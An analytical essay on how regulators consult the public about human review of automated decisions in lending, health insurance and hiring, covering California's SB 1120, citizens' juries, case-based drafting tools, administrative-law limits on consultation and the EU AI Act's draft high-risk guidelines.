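The insurers were right that much of this was already law. Under an existing provision, which the California Legislature kept in the final text, "no individual" other than a physician or competent professional could deny or modify care for medical reasons. But an insurer might have argued that the provision didn't cover software, since software isn't an individual. SB 1120 ruled out that argument, extended the restriction to delaying care, and opened the tools to inspection. It did not set a minimum time for each case or limit how many cases a clinician may decide in an hour.

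The doctors won a requirement that a clinician be involved in every refusal, and the insurers avoided a requirement that the clinician have a matching specialty. Neither side had a formal power to withhold agreement, and the legislature could have passed the bill over the objections of both, even though the result looks like a bargain. The committee described its amendments as clarifying and did not attribute them to the insurers' letter.

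### Whose interests the human serves

The committee listed ten organisations as supporters, including associations of doctors, dentists, podiatrists and hospitals, and a privacy group, Oakland Privacy. None was a patients' organisation. Patients probably wanted a clinician to decide, but doctors also had their own reasons to want this, since an insurer's refusal overrules a doctor's judgement and may cost the doctor or hospital a fee.

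Senator Becker's later bills show the doctors' interest more clearly. SB 306 targets the advance approval that insurers require for treatments they approve at least 90% of the time, according to *Defending Physicians Decisions Act Passes Legislature, Heads to Governor’s Desk*, from Becker's office. The medical association also sponsored the "Honoring Physician Decisions Act", which his office promoted as giving doctors more time for patients. So the profession wanted more human involvement when an insurer refuses a doctor's request, and less checking of the requests themselves.

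This isn't necessarily inconsistent or bad for patients. Suppose an insurer reviews 1,000 requests for a scan and refuses 80, of which 50 were needed and 30 were not. Without the review, 50 patients would get a scan they needed, everyone else would get an answer sooner, and policyholders would pay for 30 unnecessary scans. Many patients would accept that. But if the figures were reversed, or the treatment carried serious risks, patients might prefer the review while doctors still found it a nuisance. Doctors would support a rule equally in both cases, so a legislator can't tell from their support which case applies.

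The conflict is sharper at the lender, where the reviewers' jobs depend on having files to review. Suppose the loan officers' union asks for five minutes to review each file, and the extra time raises the share of errors that officers catch from 30% to 60%. They still wrongly overturn 2% of correct outputs.

| Rule | Hours a year | Errors left, out of an original 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes on all 10,000 files | 833 | 390 |
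| Five minutes on the 3,000 refusals only | 250 | 374 |

The union's rule takes 583 more hours and leaves 16 more errors, because officers checking approvals would stop 120 loans that people couldn't afford but refuse 136 people who should have been approved. The union may sincerely believe in the rule, since officers remember the bad loans they stopped and seldom hear what happened to the people they wrongly refused.

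Couriers are themselves the people affected by suspensions, so a union that bargains for careful suspension decisions is representing the right group. But other people also have a stake in these decisions. A passenger who reports a drunk driver wants the platform to suspend the driver's account within minutes. Article 10 has no exception for emergencies, so the platform needs someone on duty all night. A union that insisted on a hearing before every suspension would put passengers at risk.

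Workers should still take part in the negotiations, because employers have interests too and usually know less about how reviewers do the work. Reviewers and their employer are well placed to negotiate how a review happens, including the time for each file, training, and protection from targets. But the choice of which decisions need a review affects applicants and patients more than it affects reviewers, so a regulator should make that choice after hearing from applicants and patients and looking at error rates.

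A union could also make its case more credible by agreeing to tests with planted errors, provided managers can't use the results to discipline individuals. If the officers catch most of the errors, the union will have a much better argument for keeping those officers. If they don't, it can still ask for more time or better information, but applicants would have good reason to oppose extending the reviews to more files.

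## Deliberation by members of the public

Most people whom a lender or hospital will one day turn down belong to no union or professional body that could negotiate for them. A regulator can hear from people like them through a citizens' jury, a small, broadly representative group of the public that hears evidence, deliberates and reports. Data Justice Lab (2022), a research group in Cardiff, counts juries among the "mini-publics", along with citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls. On Arnstein's ladder, these usually count as consultation because the regulator keeps the final decision.

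### How a citizens' jury works

Juries usually have 12 to 24 members and last two to seven days, according to RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*, a toolkit from a British charity that ran its own jury on automated decisions. The steps are roughly these:

1. The body that wants advice sets a question.
2. Organisers send invitations at random or advertise, then pick from the volunteers so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and so on. They pay the jurors, typically £80 to £120 a day in Britain.
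3. Witnesses give evidence. Some explain the subject neutrally and others argue for a position, and an independent panel checks the programme for bias.
4. Jurors question the witnesses.
5. Jurors discuss the question in small groups and together, with a neutral facilitator.
6. They vote or agree recommendations, and either they or the organisers write a report.

Organisers who choose a citizens' assembly by random draw can draw only from people who volunteer. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), organisers of an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 wrote to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and a weighted draw picked 40 of them. Graduates made up 44% of those who answered and 49% of the volunteers, but the draw brought their share down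 to 37.5%. Organisers can make this kind of correction only for traits they measure, such as education, and not for those they don't, such as having free weekends.

A survey is better than a jury for finding out how common an opinion is. If half the public favoured an option, a jury of 18 drawn purely at random would give it between 5 and 13 votes 97% of the time, so a second jury could easily reverse the first one's verdict. But surveys include the opinions of people who have barely thought about the subject. In a YouGov survey of 2,074 adults for the RSA, 60% opposed automated decision systems in recruitment and criminal justice, though only 14% knew that employers used them and 9% knew that the justice system did. Jurors have time to learn what such a system does and work out what would change their minds.

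Public comment tends to attract organisations with money at stake, and commenters never have to answer the other side's questions. Jurors don't represent a client, and they must listen to people who disagree with them. But commenters see the actual draft and can object to a single word, while most juries answer a broad question and leave the drafting to someone else.

### The juries in Coventry and Manchester

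The best-documented juries on AI-assisted decisions met in 2019. The ICO and a health research centre funded them to inform guidance on explaining such decisions. The first sat in Coventry from 18 to 22 February and the second in Manchester from 25 February to 1 March, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation. Each jury had 18 members, and both had the same programme and facilitators.

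van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report that 451 people applied, mostly through a job website. The organisers chose 36 to match the census and also the spread of opinion about automation in the YouGov survey. Each juror received £500 plus expenses. The question was whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate, and the organisers turned it into a choice between three imaginary systems:

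- System A follows rules that people wrote. It can explain its decisions fully but is less accurate than a human expert.
- System B combines many decision trees. It is as accurate as an expert and can show which factors mattered, but not how.
- System C uses deep learning. It is more accurate than an expert and explains almost nothing.

Jurors chose a system for each of four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applications, and deciding which offenders to put on a rehabilitation programme. HERC, a health data research centre in Manchester, describes the programme as an alternative to the usual court procedure.

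| Scenario | System A | System B | System C | Jurors who thought an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

The jurors seem to have valued explanations for their practical use. They thought an accurate stroke diagnosis could save a life, and one noted that patients rarely ask how doctors reach a diagnosis. A rejected job applicant could use feedback to do better next time, and accuracy mattered less in hiring because jurors doubted there was always one best person for a job. An explanation might help an offender change, and would make it easier to challenge a decision based on biased data. Some jurors replied that human decisions are often biased too and that software might correct this.

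In the kidney scenario, one group compared the patient to a lottery winner, who doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. The comparison fits a patient who gets the kidney, but a patient the system has passed over three times would probably want to know why.

The choice of witnesses may also partly explain the main finding, the contrast between health and the other areas. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from people such systems had rejected. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge this.

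The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice. In practice, a hospital has to find out whether system C is more accurate, and explanations can help with that. Sometimes a simple model is as accurate as a complex one, so there is no trade-off.

The two juries agreed closely except on recruitment. Manchester's jurors split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose system B. An organiser who had run only the Coventry jury would have reported strong support for a compromise. Jurors in the same room persuade one another, so their votes are not independent. Running a second jury doubles the cost, but it is probably the best way to check a small group's result.

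### What the votes mean for human involvement

The organisers did not ask these jurors to decide when a person must take part in a decision. The closest they came was to ask applicants, before the jurors had heard any evidence, how comfortable they were with more decisions being fully automated "without human intervention" as systems improved. Of the 36 people selected, 23 were not very or not at all comfortable. The organisers used the answers to balance the groups, and van der Veer and colleagues do not report that the jurors were asked again.

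A hospital can't cite the 31 votes for system C as public support for removing the doctor, because a juror could choose system C and still want a doctor to examine the patient and overrule the system if necessary. In the kidney scenario, jurors saw telling patients about the decision and answering their questions as an integral part of the doctor's job.

However, the choice of system affects what a reviewer can do. A doctor who gets no reasons from system C can check it only by forming a separate view from the scan and the patient's symptoms. One Coventry juror described automation bias well, predicting that doctors would sometimes wrongly follow a machine that was almost always right, especially if it gave no explanation. The organisers could have asked the harder question of whether jurors would want doctors to be able to overrule system C if doctors were wrong more often than right when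 they did so. The answer would have been useful to someone writing a rule on human involvement.

van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policy makers should consider setting rules on explanation by domain instead of giving everyone the same right everywhere. The votes support that fairly well. They give weaker support for varying human involvement in the same way, because jurors might accept an unexplained diagnosis precisely because they expect a doctor to be there.

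### Panels that discussed human involvement directly

The RSA's jury came closer to the question. The RSA asked 25 to 29 people from England and Wales under what conditions, "if any", it was appropriate to use automated decision systems. The words "if any" allowed them to answer "none". *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, a study of a 30-person jury on diagnosis, used the same phrase. The question asked in Coventry and Manchester assumed that the systems would be used.

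The RSA's jurors met for four days between May and October 2018 and heard 24 expert witnesses. According to the RSA, a recruitment agency selected them using quotas, including at least 20% from ethnic minorities and at least 20% with a disability. In many of the cases they discussed, the jurors insisted that software should only predict and that a trained professional should decide. They wanted the professional to know how accurate the prediction was, be free to consider other factors, and have enough training to feel able to disagree. These conditions are close to regulators' definition of meaningful human involvement. The jurors also wanted empathy, with a person delivering bad news about treatment face to face.

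Participants did not want more human involvement in every decision. Several were open to software deciding on pay rises and promotions instead of line managers, and one preferred this because she believed her employer was discriminating against her on the basis of age. She would not have seen a rule giving managers the last word as a safeguard.

The jurors depended on witnesses to tell them how reviewers behave. They were uneasy about a tool that police in Durham used to score people's risk of reoffending, and asked whether custody sergeants could overrule it. The witnesses, one of whom oversaw the tool for the force, repeatedly assured them that a sergeant would consider the score alongside other information. But the EDPS later cited Durham as an example of officers frequently following the scores. A jury on human involvement should see figures on how often reviewers catch errors, and hear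 from a witness who doubts that reviewers catch them.

Members of a representative group may also know little about being harmed by such a decision. The RSA thought that a jury would drown out minorities' experiences, so it held two separate workshops on facial recognition with more than 20 young people from ethnic minorities, mostly men. One participant said it was easy to accept 70% accuracy "if you're never at risk of being stopped and searched". For a rule on lending, an organiser could hold similar workshops with refused applicants and call some of them as witnesses before the jury.

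DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, funded the RSA's jury, and the RSA itself wrote the report from summaries the jurors had approved. The Swiss assembly raises a similar concern because its host was the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and the centre's Professor Marcel Salathé gave the introductory talk. One of the assembly's 20 proposals was for lasting public funding for AI research, and it named EPFL as the first example. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and may well have wanted the funding anyway, but a sceptic has no way to tell, and a different host would have avoided that problem.

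More recent panels have favoured keeping people in charge, without saying much about how. An Irish jury of 24 discussed AI in healthcare from September to December 2024 and made 25 recommendations based on the belief that AI "should always work alongside humans", according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). IrishHealthPro reports that the jury held that AI can support clinicians but not replace them. Working "alongside" AI also describes a clinician who approves 100 refusals an hour, so a drafter would have to ask what the jurors meant. The Swiss participants called AI a "good servant, bad master" and wanted limits on its power to decide autonomously, but they said so only in the preamble to their report. They had four days to cover the whole of AI, and none of their 20 proposals specifies when a person must decide.

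In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies collaborated on it. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks but more open to it with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before it became final. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists such approval under "human oversight". But these users would be approving actions taken for themselves, and would usually know if the agent had picked the wrong bank account, whereas a loan officer checks a decision about a stranger on behalf of an employer. The finding supports giving people control over their own agents, but it is weak evidence about reviewers who check decisions about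 others.

The forum was a deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a larger group before and after it deliberates. Some polls add a control group that does not deliberate, which helps separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of the news. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one held in October 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's 2024 AI Act. It had 202 participants from across the country, with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado, with a control group of 67. Seven months later, Colorado replaced the Act with a framework from a working group that the governor had invited.

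A mini-public's recommendations are not binding. The 2019 juries had more influence than most, since the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, drew on them for guidance under which organisations should consider the context and impact of a decision when explaining it. This was probably helped by the fact that the ICO had commissioned the juries and was about to write the guidance. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly for the UK, which would be harder to forget than a single report, though ministers could still ignore it. The RSA warns that ignoring the results of public deliberation may damage public trust.

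### Drafting from cases

A jury's principle that software should support people and not replace them still has to be turned into a rule. One way is to have participants judge concrete decisions, then check whether the draft rule leads to the same judgments. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a web tool for this in *PolicyCraft*.

A participant adds a case that the draft might handle badly and labels it as allowed, forbidden or unclear under the current text. Everyone then votes on what ought to happen, regardless of the current text, and sees the other votes only after voting. If the majority disagrees with the label, the tool flags the mismatch and anyone can edit the text. The editor must then recheck the labels on all related cases, because an edit that fixes one can break another. If most people are unsure about a case, the tool doesn't flag it, because they need to discuss the case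 before changing the wording.

Separating the label from the vote shows whether a group disagrees about wording or about what should happen to applicants. Better drafting will help only if people agree on the outcome for every applicant and are arguing about a word such as "significant".

Kuo and colleagues tested the tool in two university classes that were writing rules on students' use of generative AI. They randomly split each class into two groups. One group had the full tool, while the other could write, edit and discuss policies but had no features for handling cases. After three days, each group voted on its own policies.

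| | Class 1, without case tools | Class 1, with case tools | Class 2, without case tools | Class 2, with case tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Policies written | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Policies with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Average disagreement | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

A policy had majority support if its votes in favour exceeded those against by more than half the number of students. The measure of disagreement is Shannon entropy. If *p* is the share of votes in favour, it equals

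−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

which is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when the votes split evenly. A policy with 18 votes for and 1 against scores 0.30, and one with 4 for and 13 against scores 0.79. Unanimous rejection also scores 0, so a low figure shows agreement, not approval.

The results favour working from cases, but the percentages exaggerate the difference in the second class. The group with the case tools produced eight well-supported policies and the other group seven, so the main gain was that fewer policies failed. Only two groups used the full tool, so a few energetic students could also have affected the results. The survey answers are more informative about why working from cases might help, because students with the full tool found it easier to understand why others agreed or disagreed. Of their new policies and edits, 32% responded to a case someone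 else had raised, compared with 19% in the other groups.

Students from outside the classes judged the policies without knowing which groups had written them, and saw no statistically significant difference in quality. Some liked being able to look up exactly what was allowed, while others found the case groups' rules too detailed to follow. The instructors had to merge and shorten the policies before using them. Both instructors were co-authors of the study and had been open to students' input from the start. Lenders and refused applicants would have more opposed interests and less equal power, and Kuo and colleagues accept that the tool can't remove such differences by itself.

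An invented example shows how the method could work on an influence threshold. Twenty people, including loan officers and refused applicants, start with a draft under which an applicant can ask for human review if software "played a significant part" in the refusal. They all like it. They then vote on three refusals by the lender from the earlier sections:

1. The officer sees a low score, spends 90 seconds on the file and refuses the loan.
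2. The officer reads the file and records a refusal, and only then sees the score, which agrees.
3. The officer sees no score, but software has condensed a year of bank statements into ten lines. The summary mentions three missed payments and leaves out that the applicant was in hospital at the time.

| Refusal | Votes for a right to review | First draft: software "played a significant part" | Second draft: the officer saw a score before deciding | Third draft: the officer saw a score, or a summary or selection made by software, before deciding |
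|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | Unclear | Review | Review |
| 2 | 5 of 20 | Unclear | No review | No review |
| 3 | 16 of 20 | Unclear | No review | Review |

The first draft was popular because each person could interpret "significant" in their own way. The second draft matches the votes on the first two refusals but not on the third, where the summary caused the harm. The third draft matches the votes on all three. It is also close to Colorado's presumption, which covers software that screens what the decision-maker sees. The group reached it without having to discuss what "non-de minimis" means.

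A loan officer might then ask about software that only picks out the payslips from a pile of documents. The third draft seems to cover such software, though few people would want it to, so the group would have to revise the draft again. If the group adds an exception for every new case, its rules will end up as long as the students' were. Kuo and colleagues suggest publishing a shorter text with the cases that illustrate it. California's first draft did something like this with its spreadsheet examples, which the agency later deleted.

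Redrafting the threshold will not satisfy the five people who wanted a review in the second case. They might point out that the officer could have misread the applicant's income without software, and that the applicant needs a second look either way. They want a right to have every refusal reviewed, which is a different rule. The group should report these five votes to the regulator instead of going back to a vaguer word that all twenty can accept.

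## What the law lets participants change

A regulator can only write rules that its statute allows, so it might agree with the five people who wanted a person to review every refusal and still be unable to require it. Courts also limit how far its final rules can differ from its draft, and in some countries they check how it treats the people it consults.

### The limits of statutory authority

A clause in an agency's rule generally has to pass three tests. The legislature must have given the agency power over the subject, the clause must not conflict with the statute's words, and it must serve the statute's purpose. California's Government Code combines the last two tests by making a regulation valid only if it is consistent with the statute and "reasonably necessary" to carry it out.

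Colorado's Department of Law could not adopt a proposal to require human review of every refused loan regardless of cost. The department has power over human review, and the proposal would serve the Act's purpose of protecting applicants, but the Act requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The department can interpret those words generously, for example by presuming that a ten-minute review is always reasonable, but it can't disregard them.

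Businesses face the same limit. The Colorado Act covers any output that is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, so the department could not have agreed to cover only decisions that software makes alone. The standard it chose is already hard to reconcile with that wording, so an applicant could challenge it in court.

In 2024 the US Supreme Court made this kind of challenge easier at the federal level. Its ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so federal judges now decide for themselves which reading is best, though state courts have their own rules. The ruling makes any compromise reached in a federal consultation less secure. Lenders and debt charities may agree on what "meaningful" should mean, but a judge who reads the statute differently doesn't have to follow their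 agreement.

When an agency says it has no power to make a change, that can also be an excuse, so participants should ask which words of the statute prevent the change. California's privacy agency maintained that both its broad and its narrow definitions were lawful, so its choice of the narrow one was a policy decision.

### How far a final rule can depart from the draft

A US federal agency must publish the substance of a proposed rule, or at least the subjects and issues involved, before it asks for comments. It can then change the text, as long as the final rule is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. Courts ask whether people who read the proposal should have foreseen the change and commented on it. If not, the agency has to reopen the comment period or risk having a court strike down the rule.

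A final rule can reverse the proposal completely and still count as a foreseeable change. In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), the Supreme Court upheld the Labor Department's decision to exempt some home-care workers employed by care agencies from wage protection it had first proposed to give them. The Court reasoned that readers should know an agency may drop a proposal after considering it. But in *Environmental Integrity Project v. EPA* (2005), a federal appeals court struck down a rule because the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed one reading of its permit rules and adopted the opposite one. The two decisions are not easy to reconcile, but an agency is probably safer abandoning a proposal than replacing it with a rule the public has not seen.

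Suppose a federal agency proposes to cover every loan decision in which a score is "a key factor":

- If the final rule says "the main factor", the agency is almost certainly safe, since the right threshold was an obvious thing to comment on.
- If the final rule instead exempts every decision with a qualified reviewer, the agency is probably safe if its notice discussed human reviewers, and at some risk if it did not.
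- If the final rule requires reviewers to hold a state licence, the agency will probably have to reopen comments, because loan officers had no reason to object to a licence that nobody had mentioned.

California has its own version of this test. If a change is "sufficiently related" to the original text, the agency must publish it for at least 15 days, but an unrelated change needs a new notice and at least 45 days. The privacy agency treated its new definition of human involvement as sufficiently related, so the 24 days it allowed exceeded the minimum.

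The test protects people from surprise, but an agency can still decide against them. It also discourages agencies from making large improvements, because reopening comments takes months. Colorado reduced that problem by publishing both versions of its threshold at the start.

### The Gunning principles

English law imposes no general duty to consult, but a public body that does consult must do so fairly, even if it had no obligation to start. The test comes from a 1985 case about school closures in Brent, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*. Stephen Sedley, a barrister in the case, proposed four requirements and the judge adopted them:

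1. The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals and respond intelligently.
3. It must allow adequate time.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

Suppose an English council wants software to decide applications for hardship payments, and consults on when a person must review the refusals. The council can have a preferred option while its proposals are still at a formative stage. But if it has already signed a five-year contract for software that sends refusals automatically, it isn't really consulting on whether a person should check them first.

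To respond intelligently, people would need to know how often the software is wrong, how long a review takes and probably which alternatives the council has rejected. In *R (Moseley) v Haringey* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled against a council that had consulted on cutting council tax support for poorer residents. The council had implied that the cut was unavoidable, without explaining that it could have raised the tax, reduced services or used its reserves. A council could be making the same mistake if it offered to review refusals only on request and didn't mention that it had considered reviewing them before they took effect.

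Two weeks might be enough for the software's supplier to respond, but not for an advice charity that first has to find people who have been refused. The fourth principle requires councillors to know what people told them, though not to agree with it. If a claimant wrote "your letter never told me I could ask for a person" and officials summarised this only as "concerns about communication", the councillors can hardly have considered the point.

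The ICO's consultation in spring 2026 would probably satisfy the first three principles, since the ICO published a full draft with an impact assessment and allowed two months for responses. Whether it satisfies the fourth depends on what the ICO does with those responses.

Winning a case on these grounds may achieve little. The court reviews how the council consulted, not whether its rule is any good, and if the challenge succeeds, the usual remedy is another consultation. Judges must normally refuse even that if a proper consultation would very probably have led to much the same outcome. In the Haringey case, the Supreme Court declared the consultation unlawful but did not order a new one. The threat of a case may matter more than the case, because it gives the council's lawyers a reason to insist on a proper consultation.

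### What the lawyers do

A regulator's lawyers check each proposed clause against the statute, draft the text and help to answer comments. They write those answers partly for a future judge, and admitting a gap in the text would help anyone who later sues over it. This may explain why official replies so often say that the existing wording already covers a point, as California's agency did when people wanted the word "time" in its definition.

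Companies' lawyers suggest wording and put objections on the record, since American courts often refuse to consider an argument that nobody raised with the agency. Once a text is published, they tell clients how to comply with it or avoid falling under it. This advice reaches far more companies than the regulator's own explanations, so it strongly influences what a rule means in practice.

Lawyers for campaign groups try to show that the law already requires what the group wants. In a typical example, *AI Consultation Submission high risk classification*, the civil liberties group Liberties asked the European Commission in July 2025 to affirm that classifying a biometric system as high-risk does not weaken the AI Act's separate bans on some of these systems. Liberties based the request on the EU's charter of rights. A regulator can't dismiss such a request as outside its powers. But the people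 who prepare it could have spent that time collecting accounts from applicants whom a system rejected, which are harder for a regulator to get elsewhere.

### From "a human should really look at it" to a clause

A claimant who says "a human should really look at it" has made a reasonable demand that no inspector could enforce. A lawyer would turn it into a clause by asking what each part means:

- "A human" becomes an employee who has the training to interpret the software's output and the authority to change the decision.
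- "Should" becomes "must, before a refusal takes effect".
- "Look at it" becomes a review of the application, the supporting documents and anything the claimant has sent in.
- "Really" becomes a written record of the evidence the employee relied on and the reasons for the decision.

The last change alters the demand most. The claimant asked for somebody's attention, but an inspector can't observe attention, so the clause requires a record that can be checked. An employee can produce that record without paying attention. The claimant may also have wanted to be listened to, and the clause no longer covers that. But it now includes training and authority, which the claimant didn't think to ask for and which probably matter more than good intentions.

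Lawyers make these substitutions because an employer who can be fined for a breach is entitled to know in advance what counts as a breach, and that pushes drafters towards requirements they can count or file. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) show how hard such requirements are to write. They explain that "proper" in the AI Act's phrase "proper human review" means "meaningful and comprehensive", which is no easier to test. They also say that the reviewer should consider the software's result together with the various elements of the original human assessment, which is more useful because an inspector can compare the review with the file.

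Drafters can find out what part of the claimants' meaning the clause has lost by reading it back to them with an example. An employee who opens every document, spends four minutes on the case and pastes in three sentences of reasons from the previous file may well satisfy the clause. If the claimants say this isn't what they meant, the drafters might add a requirement to test reviewers with planted errors, which comes closer to measuring attention than any record does.

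### The EU consults while the law is changing

The Commission's draft explains which systems count as high-risk under the AI Act, and therefore which employers, lenders and public offices need trained overseers. High-risk systems are subject to the Act's strictest duties, including human oversight under Article 14. The Commission consulted on the draft while the legislature was changing the Act.

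| Date | The guidelines | The law |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | First public consultation | High-risk duties due to start in August 2026 |
| 2 February 2026 | The Commission misses its legal deadline | |
| 7 May 2026 | | Agreement in principle to postpone the duties |
| 19 May 2026 | Draft published, with comments due by 23 June | |
| 23 July 2026 | Extended comment period ends | |
| 27 July 2026 | | Amending law takes effect |
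| 2 December 2027 | | Duties start for the uses listed in Annex III, such as lending and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | | Duties start for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

The Act had required the guidelines by 2 February, according to the text of the first consultation in AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk*. The draft appeared three and a half months late. By then, the EU had agreed in principle to postpone the duties, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a note by the law firm William Fry, argues that readers have to consider the guidance and the new deadlines together. That is right, because the postponement made the late draft much less harmful. Without it, companies would have had ten weeks from the draft's publication until the duties began.

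The Commission considers only responses submitted through its online questionnaire, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Feedback sought on EC guidelines for high-risk AI systems classification* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for large software companies, reproduces the full questionnaire in its response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). The questionnaire is in English only. Respondents choose a section, give a paragraph number and explain the problem, often in no more than 500 characters, or about 80 words. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration* reports that sixteen arbitration bodies, which administer private alternatives to court, set out their objections in a joint letter. Under its terms, the Commission would consider these objections only if the bodies also submitted them through the questionnaire.

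The format suits a lawyer who wants to change one word in paragraph 103 much better than a rejected job applicant, who would first have to work out which paragraph had caused the problem. However, it makes answers easier to compare. The Commission had also held workshops in December 2025, where people could speak at more length.

Guidelines can't change the Act. The European Commission acknowledges in the draft that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. To change the list of high-risk uses or the conditions for an exemption, the Commission has to adopt a delegated act, a separate legal measure that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The questionnaire had a section on the yearly review of the list, where people could request changes, but the Commission could not make those changes through the guidelines.

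### Can a reviewer take a system out of the high-risk category?

Under the draft, adding a human reviewer generally doesn't change a system's classification, because classification depends on what the system's developer (the provider) intends it to be used for. In California, by contrast, a decision falls outside the rules if a qualified person reviews it. The draft's approach removes much of the incentive to hire a reviewer just to avoid regulation.

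But human involvement can still matter indirectly. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system on the high-risk list if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without "proper human review".
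- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions.

The exemption is not available to a system that profiles people. The lender in the earlier examples therefore cannot use it, because its scoring software profiles applicants. The system would still be high-risk even if the officer spent an hour on every file. Most systems that score or rank people probably profile them too, so the dispute over human involvement mainly concerns tools that search, sort or check.

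CDT Europe, a digital rights group, argued that several of the draft's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the category, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. It asked for more emphasis on automation bias and for no exemptions for systems that materially influence decisions, even if they appear to meet one of the conditions.

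In one of the draft's examples, software checks benefit decisions that officials have already made and flags those that differ from past practice. An official then decides whether the difference is relevant. The draft suggests that such a tool could be exempt. Suppose it flags 100 approved claims in a month, and officials reopen them and refuse 80. Those may be 80 corrected mistakes if the officials reviewed the claims carefully, but if they simply trusted the software, it in effect made the decision to refuse those 80 people.

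The provider has to classify the tool before selling it, when it can't know how carefully customers will review the tool's output. It can only state in the instructions that they should review it carefully. If the tool is exempt, the Act's duty to give overseers training and authority doesn't apply. The exemption therefore depends on good human review but removes the rules meant to ensure it. This makes CDT Europe's criticism strong for this example. It is weaker for a tool that only finds the relevant legal provisions, since the official still has to assess the claim.

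Businesses wanted human involvement to count for more. BSA asked the Commission to confirm that a tool does not materially influence a decision if its output needs "substantive human interpretation". That would exempt far too much, because a score of 62 needs interpretation and can still determine the outcome. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines*, the Association for Competitive Technology, which represents small developers, made the more careful request that human involvement support an exemption if it is genuine and can alter the outcome. However, software can still influence an outcome that a reviewer has the power to change.

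| Request | From | Could the guidelines grant it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct examples that imply oversight removes high-risk status | CDT Europe | Yes, the examples are the Commission's own |
| Treat tax credits as public assistance where they affect access to support | CDT Europe | Yes, if the Act's wording can bear that meaning |
| Let genuine human involvement support an exemption | ACT | Only as evidence that one of the four conditions is met |
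| Exempt tools whose output needs human interpretation | BSA | Probably not, since such tools can affect the substance of a decision |
| Don't treat good-faith mistakes about the exemption as evasion for a transition period | BSA | Only as non-binding advice to the authorities that enforce the Act |
| Move the cut-off date for older systems to December 2027 | BSA | No, that needed a change in the law |

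Law firms have mostly given clients the Commission's basic answer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) says there is no exemption for having a human in the loop. Hogan Lovells adds that human involvement may still help to show that a condition is met, and that documentation is key. A provider that follows this advice will describe its tool as "preparatory" and keep a file to support the description. But under the draft, a tool that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case is not preparatory, however the provider describes it.

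The final guidelines had not replaced the draft by mid-November 2026, when Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) was still using the draft to advise employers. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, so it is too early to know whether CDT Europe or the software companies changed anything.

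BSA got the cut-off date it wanted, but from the legislature. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after a cut-off date, which the draft still gave as 2 August 2026. BSA objected on 15 July. The amending law, which took effect 12 days later, tied the cut-off to the new start dates, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Given the timing, BSA's answer to the questionnaire is very unlikely to have caused the change.

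This change may affect applicants more than anything in the guidelines. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it never significantly changes the tool's design. Under the original dates, it would have had to meet those duties from the start. The amending law's recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Those are reasonable grounds for giving companies more time, but they don't explain why tools sold in the meantime should stay exempt after the standards are ready.

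## Who is heard, and whether it changes the rule

The European Commission's questionnaire on high-risk systems was open to people rejected by a recruitment tool as well as to the software trade group BSA, but probably few of those people answered it. A regulator must decide whose answers it needs before it can judge whether the right people responded.

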